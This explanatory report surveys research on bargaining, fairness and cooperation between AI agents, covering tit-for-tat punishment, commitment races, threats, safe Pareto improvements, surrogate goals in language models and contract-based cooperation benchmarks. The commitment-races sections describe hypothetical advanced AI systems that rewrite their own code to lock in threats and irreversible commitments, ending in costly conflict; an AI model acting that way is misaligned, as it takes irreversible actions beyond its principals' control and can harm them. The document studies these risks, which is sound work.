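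The agents played four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate, and the repeated concert game has two. The fourth was a new, asymmetric Coin Game, in which some coins can be collected only if both agents move onto them together. Always collecting these shared coins gives the highest total but favors one agent. Each agent can also collect certain coins of its own color by itself, so an inequality-averse rule lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take one of these.

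Scoring the results with a single welfare function would favor one rule of fairness over the others, so the researchers gave each pair of agents the highest score its outcome earned under any of the rules in the experiment. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of those rules, and 0 means cooperation failed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different ones. LOLA had trouble in the concert game even though nobody had given it a rule, because some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Every pair did well in self-play, but agents from different runs could fail to coordinate.

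In the asymmetric Coin Game, two sum-maximising tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse ones scored 0.95. When a sum-maximiser played in the first position against an inequality-averse agent, the score was 0.12. With the positions reversed, it was 0.92. A likely explanation is that the shared coins favored the agent in the first position. A sum-maximiser in that position would tolerate some inequality in its own favor and object when its partner took an extra coin. An inequality-averse agent there would allow extra coins, but its sum-maximising partner would never take them. As with the pie, the harm would then come from each agent following the rule that favors it.

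Some of the evidence is weaker. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behavior. The researchers labelled the agents slightly closer to the highest total reward "utilitarian", and mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. They also discarded some runs, including those in which tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise total reward in the concert game learned the equal outcome instead. All the agents were small by today's standards, and each knew its partner's rewards exactly. Agents that had to guess each other's rewards could also disagree about what those rewards are.

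### When a fair partner looks like a cheat

A tit-for-tat agent has to decide what counts as a defection. At each step, each of Stastny and colleagues' agents compared its partner's reward with what the partner would have got by following the agent's own cooperative policy. If the partner kept getting more, the agent treated this as cheating. The agent therefore can't distinguish an inequality-averse partner that takes an extra coin to even things up from a partner that takes it out of greed.

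In the original algorithm, the agent punished its partner by playing selfishly, but Stastny and colleagues' agents punished more severely, by trying to make the partner's reward as low as possible. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they could do this by waiting instead of helping to collect the shared coins. The partner, which was following its own rule, may then classify the punishment as a defection and punish it in turn. Stastny and colleagues prove that if both agents punish deviations permanently, each can end up with no more than the lowest reward its opponent could have held it to from the start.

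The concert game has the opposite problem. The tit-for-tat agents correctly did not treat a different choice of concert as a defection, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept going to different concerts. Permanent punishment would have looked the same. Rose can hold Bill to a payoff of 1 by always choosing Bach, but she would also do this if she thought Bach was the fair choice. Bill can't tell from her moves whether she is punishing him or waiting for him to switch to Bach.

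Baumann recommends punishing in proportion to the offence, so that agents with different ideas of fairness can at least cooperate partially. An agent would estimate how cooperative its partner is, then cooperate to a similar or slightly higher degree. This would limit the damage from a mistaken accusation, but Baumann did not test the approach. The estimate can also be wrong if the two agents understand the situation differently.

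### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent a set of acceptable rules, and they call such an agent norm-adaptive. It starts with one rule from its set. If the partner's behavior fits a different rule in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behavior that fits none of them. Checking for other acceptable rules before punishing keeps the agent from punishing a partner that merely has a different idea of fairness.

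In the experiments, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable fairness rule in common, and often only one of them needed to accept more than one rule. In the asymmetric Coin Game, an inequality-averse agent and a sum-maximiser scored 0.12 when each accepted only its own rule. They scored 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent also accepted the sum-maximising rule, and 0.91 when the sum-maximiser also accepted the inequality-averse rule. They also scored 0.91 when both agents accepted both rules.

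Two flexible agents can get the same result as a shared coin toss without sharing a coin. Suppose Rose's and Bill's agents each choose between the two rules with equal probability, and choose again whenever they go to different concerts. They have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so they need two attempts on average. Once they match, they are equally likely to have settled on Bach or Stravinsky. Over many long games, Rose would average close to 3 and Bill close to 1.5, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

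Each side would like its preferred outcome to be more likely. If Rose's agent chooses Bach nine times out of ten and Bill's agent still chooses evenly, they match just as quickly and end up at Bach 90% of the time. If Bill's agent favors Stravinsky just as strongly, the two outcomes become equally likely again, but the agents now need between five and six attempts on average to match.

A completely stubborn agent shifts the odds as far as possible in its own favor. If Bill's agent accepts only Stravinsky, Rose's flexible agent will keep choosing again until it also picks Stravinsky. The table shows what each side would average in a long game, ignoring the first few rounds.

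| | Bill's agent is flexible | Bill's agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rose's agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Rose's agent insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Rose's principal expects a stubborn opponent, she should choose a flexible agent, which gets 2 instead of 0. If she expects a flexible opponent, she should choose a stubborn agent, which gets 4 instead of 3. Bill's principal faces the same choice, and both may have to choose without knowing which kind of agent the other has built.

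Stastny and colleagues prove that better engineering can't remove this trade-off. Suppose Rose's agent maximises the sum and Bill's maximises the smaller payoff. Suppose also that each agent's policy is an equilibrium when both sides follow its rule, so nobody can profitably exploit it. Rose's agent can't average more than 2 against Bill's. If it could, Rose would do better by using it than by going along with the Stravinsky agreement, which then wouldn't be an equilibrium. Likewise, Bill can't average more than 1. Two unexploitable policies therefore get at most 2 and 1, two thirds of what a shared coin toss would give them, even if the agents can exchange messages. The agents can do better against each other only if at least one of them is exploitable.

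The researchers suggest that future agents might settle the disagreement by discussing which axioms a fair rule should satisfy. Language models can at least have that discussion, but the researchers' own agents couldn't, because they only had a list of rules and a fixed procedure for switching between them.

### Focal points and language models

People often coordinate without discussing principles. Two strangers trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, options that stand out to everyone. An equal split is a natural focal point in bargaining, and so is a shared coin toss in a symmetric concert game. An asymmetric game may have several focal points or none.

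*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same options stand out to language models as to people. More than 20 models answered the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players succeed by choosing the same answer. In the main comparison, seven open models that were explicitly told to coordinate did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. They did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where they chose the central answer too often. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

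Models from the same family coordinated better with each other than mixed groups did. Agents can fail to coordinate because different options stand out to them, even when they don't care which one they choose. This is a milder version of normative disagreement. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised coordination to the human level or above.

In another of the study's games, two players with conflicting interests each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues matched OpenAI's open models with recorded choices by students. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like a simple program that assigns each disk to the nearest player. It averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. When the researchers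 told it to be greedy, its average fell to 27.3. A visible cue such as distance can therefore settle a conflict without any theory of fairness, as long as both sides notice it.

Language models have persistently struggled with concert games that have symmetric payoffs. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten-round games and failed to coordinate with a simple partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. It improved when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move first. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports coordination ranging from near-perfect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to very little for Llama 3.1 405B.

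In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves, once, without communication. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. In the concert game, where one copy has to give up its favorite while the other keeps its own, players who randomize privately in equilibrium score 0. GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5 in this game, while Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model from Google, scored −0.88. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps when both need to make the same choice for the same reason, but it can hurt in the concert game because two copies that reason alike may both insist or both give way.

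Several studies have paired models from different developers. Affonso's matches included symmetric concert games, and the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. These rates combine six coordination games, so they don't show how often mixed pairs failed in the concert games.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in a game about sharing resources. Each agent needed particular mixtures of materials, such as wood and stone, for private projects. The agents could send up to five messages each before buying, and if they bought more than the supply, both got nothing. When their goals conflicted most, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, which come from different developers, together earned 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, more than two copies of Sonnet (63.7%) or two copies of GPT-5 mini (68.2%).

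Equal splits were one of the main causes of failure in that study. Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information, but pairs often divided the materials equally instead. If every project needs six units of wood, for example, an equal split of ten leaves both agents with five they can't use, and both would do better by taking turns. None of the four bargaining rules would select an equal division of materials in such a case. The agents may have kept choosing it because it is easy to propose and hard to object to.

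Agents seem less inclined to treat each other equally when they are very different. In the bidding experiments by Yao, Chen and Zhang, agents that valued the resource slightly differently bid alike, although one of them could have gained by bidding differently. When the researchers widened the gap, the agents switched abruptly to self-interested bids.

None of these experiments tested models from different developers in a game like the asymmetric concert game. Akata and colleagues included asymmetric games but used only OpenAI's models. Yao, Zou and Hawkins balanced their scenarios so that both agents could earn the same amount alone and the best joint plan could favor either one. Liang and Xu paired different developers' models in unequal roles, but their models negotiated over a price, which allows intermediate compromises that Rose and Bill's concert game doesn't.

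A principal also can't assume that a language model will follow the rule it receives. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave one agent an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and had it negotiate over hospital resources with an agent that had no framework or a deliberate bias. The final allocations could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own proposal met. But the agents with a framework did not consistently pursue its goals, so two principals who agree on a rule could still have agents that divide things differently.

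## How do threats and early commitments lead to disagreement?

Two agents can fail to agree even when they know each other's limits and share an idea of fairness, because each may try to gain an advantage before the bargaining starts. An agent can threaten to harm the other side if there is no deal, or commit to a demand it can't take back. Both tactics work well against an opponent that gives way, but they can be disastrous if both sides use them.

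### Choosing the disagreement point

Nash took the disagreement point as given in his 1950 model, but in 1953 he let the players choose it. Each player first picks a threat, an action they must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players then divide the gains as in the original model.

Suppose Rose and Bill can pay each other, and a unit of payment is worth the same to both. A swap produces 4 in total, the most that the cap game allows, and payments let them divide this total however they like. If the talks fail, Rose gets d₁ and Bill gets d₂. The Nash bargaining solution gives each player their disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so Rose gets

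d₁ + (4 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

and Bill gets the rest. The split depends only on the difference d₁ − d₂, which Rose wants to be large and Bill wants to be small. The table shows this difference for each pair of threats.

| | Bill threatens to cooperate | Bill threatens to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Rose threatens to cooperate | 0 | −3 |
| Rose threatens to defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever Bill threatens, Rose does better by threatening to defect, and the same is true for Bill. The disagreement point is therefore mutual defection, (1, 1), and each gets 2 from the agreement. If Rose had promised to hand over her cap even without a deal, the disagreement point would have been (0, 3), and the agreement would have given her only 0.5 and Bill 3.5.

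In this formula, lowering Bill's disagreement payoff by 1 helps Rose as much as raising her own by 1. Suppose she threatens to damage Bill's property if they don't agree, which would lower her payoff by 1 and his by 3. The disagreement point moves from (1, 1) to (0, −2), so Rose gets 3 from the agreement and Bill gets 1, even though she never carries out the threat. Bill now has a reason to make the same threat. If he does, the disagreement point becomes (−3, −3) and the split returns to 2 each. Neither has gained anything, but if the talks fail, each ends up 5 worse off than with a deal, instead of 1.

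Players in Nash's model always reach an agreement, so they never carry out their threats. Real negotiators sometimes fail to agree, and carrying out a threat then hurts both sides. Rose would have no selfish reason to lose 1 to hurt Bill once the talks were over, so he will believe her threat only if something forces her to carry it out.

### Tying one's own hands

Bargainers can bind themselves to demands as well as to threats. Suppose the rice seller signs a contract to pay a third party $10 if he sells for less than $1.90. The buyer could still offer $1.50, but the seller would lose money by accepting it. If she has seen the contract and her only alternative costs $2.00, her best reply is to pay $1.90. The seller gets 40 cents more than $1.50 because he committed himself not to accept less than $1.90.

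In an influential 1956 essay on the tactic of binding oneself, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls seeing this tactic continually in foreign-aid and military negotiations while he worked on the Marshall Plan.

The tactic fails if the buyer has already committed to paying no more than $1.10. For a simpler case, suppose two agents divide 10 units, and each commits to demanding either 4 or 6 without seeing the other's choice.

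| | Other agent demands 4 | Other agent demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Agent demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which one agent demands 6 and the other 4, but identical agents can't tell which of them should get more. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses randomly between the two demands. If the other agent demands 6 with probability q, demanding 6 earns 6(1 − q) on average, while demanding 4 always earns 4. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so q is one third.

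Each agent demands 6 one time in three, so the talks fail one time in nine, when both demand 6. Each gets 4 on average, although an equal split would give each of them 5. Of the 2 units they lose on average, 1.11 come from failed talks and 0.89 from cases where both demand 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed.

Agents that misjudge each other can do much worse. An agent does better by demanding 6 whenever the chance that the other agent will also demand 6 is below one third. If both agents believe the chance is that low, both demand 6 and get nothing.

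Threats change these odds. Suppose each agent loses 6 if the talks fail, instead of getting 0. Demanding 6 now earns 6(1 − q) − 6q on average, which equals 4 when q is one sixth. The talks then fail only one time in 36, but each agent still expects 4 because each failure does more damage. If failure did less damage, the agents would demand 6 more often.

Commitments are less dangerous when bargainers can back down. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers can concede at a cost, and those who are familiar with each other agree immediately. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, players may or may not turn out to be bound by what they announced. As their power to commit shrinks towards zero, the results approach the version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining power.

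### Racing to commit

If one agent can visibly commit to 6 before the other has chosen, the other's best reply is to demand 4, so each wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises the concern that this incentive could push advanced AI systems into making commitments before they have thought them through.

The argument is about "consequentialists", here meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, even unprovoked ones, unless giving in would invite too many more threats.

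Being first in this race depends on what an agent knows when it commits, as well as on when it commits. An agent that learns what its opponent has committed to will adapt to it, so an agent that commits in ignorance can do better than one that has studied the situation carefully. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing early.

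In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, and the other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. The small agents that Stastny and colleagues trained also punished each other over honest differences about fairness, but they could do far less damage.

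One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when the system knows least. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight costly battles over them. But a person can't permanently commit to something on a whim, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. Kokotajlo describes these claims as weakly held and isn't certain the problem is big.

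*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. Taking away these systems' ability to make commitments would not be a safe way to prevent conflict, because conflict can also start when one side can't commit. In a comment on a version of the agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton gives the example of a state losing power to a rival. The state may attack while it is still strong, because the rival can't credibly promise to respect today's terms later. This can happen even if both sides know everything relevant and can divide whatever they are fighting over.

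### Can agents avoid the race?

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considers whether agents could make their commitments conditional. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can see what the other has done until later. They would avoid a clash if each commitment included an exception for cases where the other AI had made an incompatible demand. But an opponent that sees this exception can lock in 60% and wait for the conditional agent to back down. Each AI may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, for the same reason that a principal in the asymmetric concert game might prefer a stubborn agent.

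Agents that can verify each other's commitments could avoid making incompatible ones, but only if they check before binding themselves. Verification also makes an aggressive commitment more believable, which increases the reward for making one first.

An agent could also refuse to reward early commitment. In the game with 10 units, it could demand 6 whenever its opponent had already committed to 6, so that the opponent would get nothing. A gentler policy is to accept 4 from such an opponent with a probability of 80%. The opponent then expects 4.8, less than the 5 it would get from an equal split, and the agents still usually reach a deal. For either policy to work, the opponent has to learn about it before committing, so the refusal is itself a kind of early commitment. The two sides also have to agree that an equal split is fair.

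Some people think sufficiently intelligent systems will solve the problem themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an AI could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

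### Making conflict harmless without changing the bargaining

Another approach is to let agents make incompatible demands but reduce the harm that follows. However, agents demand more when failure harms them less. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a way to avoid this problem for agents that follow their principals' instructions.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

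| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each delegate does better with an army whatever the other side does, so both will raise one. This leaves only the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both delegates make demands, the countries go to war and each country loses 3. The countries' parliaments could order both delegates to refrain, for a payoff of 1 each. But a parliament that expects its delegate to win the desert, for a payoff of 2, would reject that order.

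Oesterheld and Conitzer propose different instructions.

1. Each parliament forbids its delegate to raise an army, on condition that the other parliament does the same.
2. Each tells its delegate to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.
3. The delegates now face the same payoffs as in the top left of the table, so they should play the same way as before.
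4. If both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning it leaves no player worse off however the agents would otherwise have played. The parliaments don't have to predict what their delegates will do or agree on who should get the desert. If the delegates choose at random as in the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert one time in four, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

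The false payoff in step 2 is essential. If the parliaments only banned armies, demanding the desert would become the dominant move, and both countries would get 1. A country whose delegate would have won the desert without the ban would lose 1 by agreeing to it.

The scheme needs binding instructions that both sides can see, because if Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5, while Aliceland got −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates ignore dominated moves and play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. A delegate that knows a clash is now harmless might bargain harder, which would break the last assumption. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study versions that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

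Payments between the players make such improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a game of Chicken in which two players each lose 9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. One player has another move that gives the other player 8 and itself nothing, which it would never choose on its own. By using that move and sharing the 8, or by randomising between outcomes, the players can move every payoff halfway towards 5. Each player then loses 2 in a crash instead of 9, and a lone swerver gets 3 instead of 1. All the payoffs change by the same rule, so neither player has a reason to play differently. In tests on randomly generated games, payments substantially increased the number and size of safe improvements.

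### When would an agent refuse?

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it fears that its opponent will bargain harder once conflict is less costly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this with programs that can read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

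DiGiovanni and colleagues let the assistants renegotiate. Each assistant keeps its original strategy, but if the two strategies would clash and both assistants propose the same better outcome, they switch to that outcome. In this example, they could agree on slot 3, which gives each principal 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players are willing to use some form of renegotiation if they are sure nobody will punish them for it. Under similar assumptions, players will also accept a fallback that gives each the least they could get from any Pareto-optimal agreement, which is 1 here. An assistant that insists on its favorite slot and ends up with this fallback gets no more than if it had given way completely.

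But the fallback also makes insisting less risky. With it, an assistant that insists on its favorite slot gets 3 or 1 instead of 3 or nothing, while giving way never earns more than 1. If both assistants choose their strategies with the fallback in mind, both may insist every time. The principals would then always get 1 each, for a total of 2, although either of the first two slots would have given them 4 in total.

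The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It suggests that an agent could agree to renegotiate only if the other agent makes the same demands it would have made had the first agent not taken part. The first agent would then need a way to check what those demands would have been. This condition might still not be enough, because an opponent that stays out of renegotiation could bargain harder against any agent that takes part.

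Agents may also want different improvements. Suppose the two countries could choose a version of the scheme in which Aliceland peacefully gets the desert whenever both delegates demand it. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original, so they would have to bargain over which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept whichever version the other side proposes and still expect to gain.

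### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent to redirect threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses to give in and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

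Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. She also needs a reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both threats work equally well. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the harmless threat. Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, a surrogate goal doesn't leave Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals, reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with three versions: an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model could give in or refuse, and the researchers wanted it to give in to the money-burning threats as often as it had originally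 given in to the ordinary ones.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. Using a separate prompt for each step, the model checked whether the scenario contained a money-burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. Separating the steps kept the model from noticing that the original threat was harmless. Training GPT-3.5 directly on examples worked about as well as the three-step method.

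The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by no more than 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Direct training changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning changed them by more than 10.

The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In early trials, some never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before they could run their experiment. The experiment had no live opponent, so it doesn't show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

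There appear to be no published experiments in which language models choose threats against each other or race to commit before they bargain, so the case for expecting commitment races rests on theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in conversations and later in negotiations between agents. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

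## Can contracts, mediators or readable source code secure cooperation?

Most language models that defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate if they can first sign a contract or hand their decision to a mediator, as long as somebody reliable enforces the contract or runs the mediator. In theory, programs that can read each other's source code can also cooperate in a single meeting. These arrangements let a player commit to cooperating only if the other player does too, which is safer than committing unconditionally. They can prevent cheating, but they don't determine how the players should split the gains.

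### How a mediator and a contract change the game

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who asks. Suppose Rose and Bill can each hand over their cap, keep it, or delegate the choice to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator hands over both caps. If only one delegates, it keeps that player's cap for them. The cap game then has a third option (Rose's payoff comes first).

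| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects | Bill delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Rose defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rose delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bill makes his own move, Rose gets as much by delegating as by defecting. If he delegates, she gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. She therefore never does worse by delegating, and she has to trust the mediator but not Bill. This depends on the mediator defecting for a player who delegates alone. If it always cooperated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defection would be dominant again.

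A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose Rose and Bill sign a contract under which each player who hands over a cap receives 2 from the other. If both hand over their caps, the payments cancel out.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Rose defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Rose now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Bill does, so cooperation is dominant. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because a player gains exactly 1 by keeping a cap. The contract has to bind both players. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that promises of payment don't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player makes them alone.

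### Four arrangements compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. Every combination of models played three times in each of four games:

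- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the cap game's payoffs.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, whoever named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets it minus 2. Each player wants to go just below the other, which drives both down to 2.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep one unit or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
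- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does.

Playing once with no special arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game.

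With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's record. For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players then voted on the proposals and played with the winning proposal in place.

The table shows average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The other columns combine all four games on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

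| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | All four games | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 1.36 | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 1.41 | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 80% | 100% |

The differences surprised the researchers, who had proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Contracts may have worked best because they require the least reasoning. Once both players have signed a good contract, cooperating is each player's best move whatever the other does, while in a repeated game each player has to predict how the other will react.

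### Why reputation did so badly

If Rose cheats Bill and they keep playing each other, Bill can punish her himself. When partners change, strangers have to punish her based on her record, which can be misleading. For example, Rose may have kept her cap because her last partner, Carol, was a known cheat. A stranger who sees only that Rose defected may punish her unfairly. To judge her fairly, the stranger needs to see Carol's record too.

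The models didn't benefit from this extra information, and cooperated slightly less when they had it. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their written reasoning under reputation, much more often than under the other arrangements.

When models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could see their partners' own records, their average payoff was 1.54 with a 70% chance of another round and 1.32 with a 90% chance. This contradicts the theory of repeated games, in which selfish players should earn more at 90% because a reputation is worth more when there are more rounds in which to use it. The models may cope badly with long histories.

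### Contracts and mediators that models design

The models were fairly good at designing these arrangements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to the mediator. The vote also filtered out bad proposals, so a group needed only one good proposal.

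Weaker models caused many of the remaining failures. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

A contract can also make someone who signs it worse off. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely between runs. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Contracts only move points between players, so Qwen's average above 1.5 must have come partly at others' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

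The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without any arrangement, the more cooperative models died out and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled the arrangement badly lost users, and almost all the remaining models cooperated. This suggests that competition between models need not destroy cooperation. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not how it behaved. A firm could train an agent specifically to exploit a contract or a mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

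The experimenters' software also enforced every contract and followed every mediator's rule exactly. Two firms that trade through AI agents would need a court, a payment system or a trusted platform to do the same.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

If agents can read each other's code, they may be able to cooperate without contracts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He called a Nash equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

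If Rose and Bill both submit this program, each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they meet only once.

The program doesn't have to analyse its opponent's code, since it only checks whether two files match character by character. This also makes it fragile. If Bill writes the same rule with an extra space or a different variable name, both programs defect. Two companies working separately would almost certainly produce different files, even if both wanted to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that depend on such a match "very brittle".

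### Programs that look for a proof

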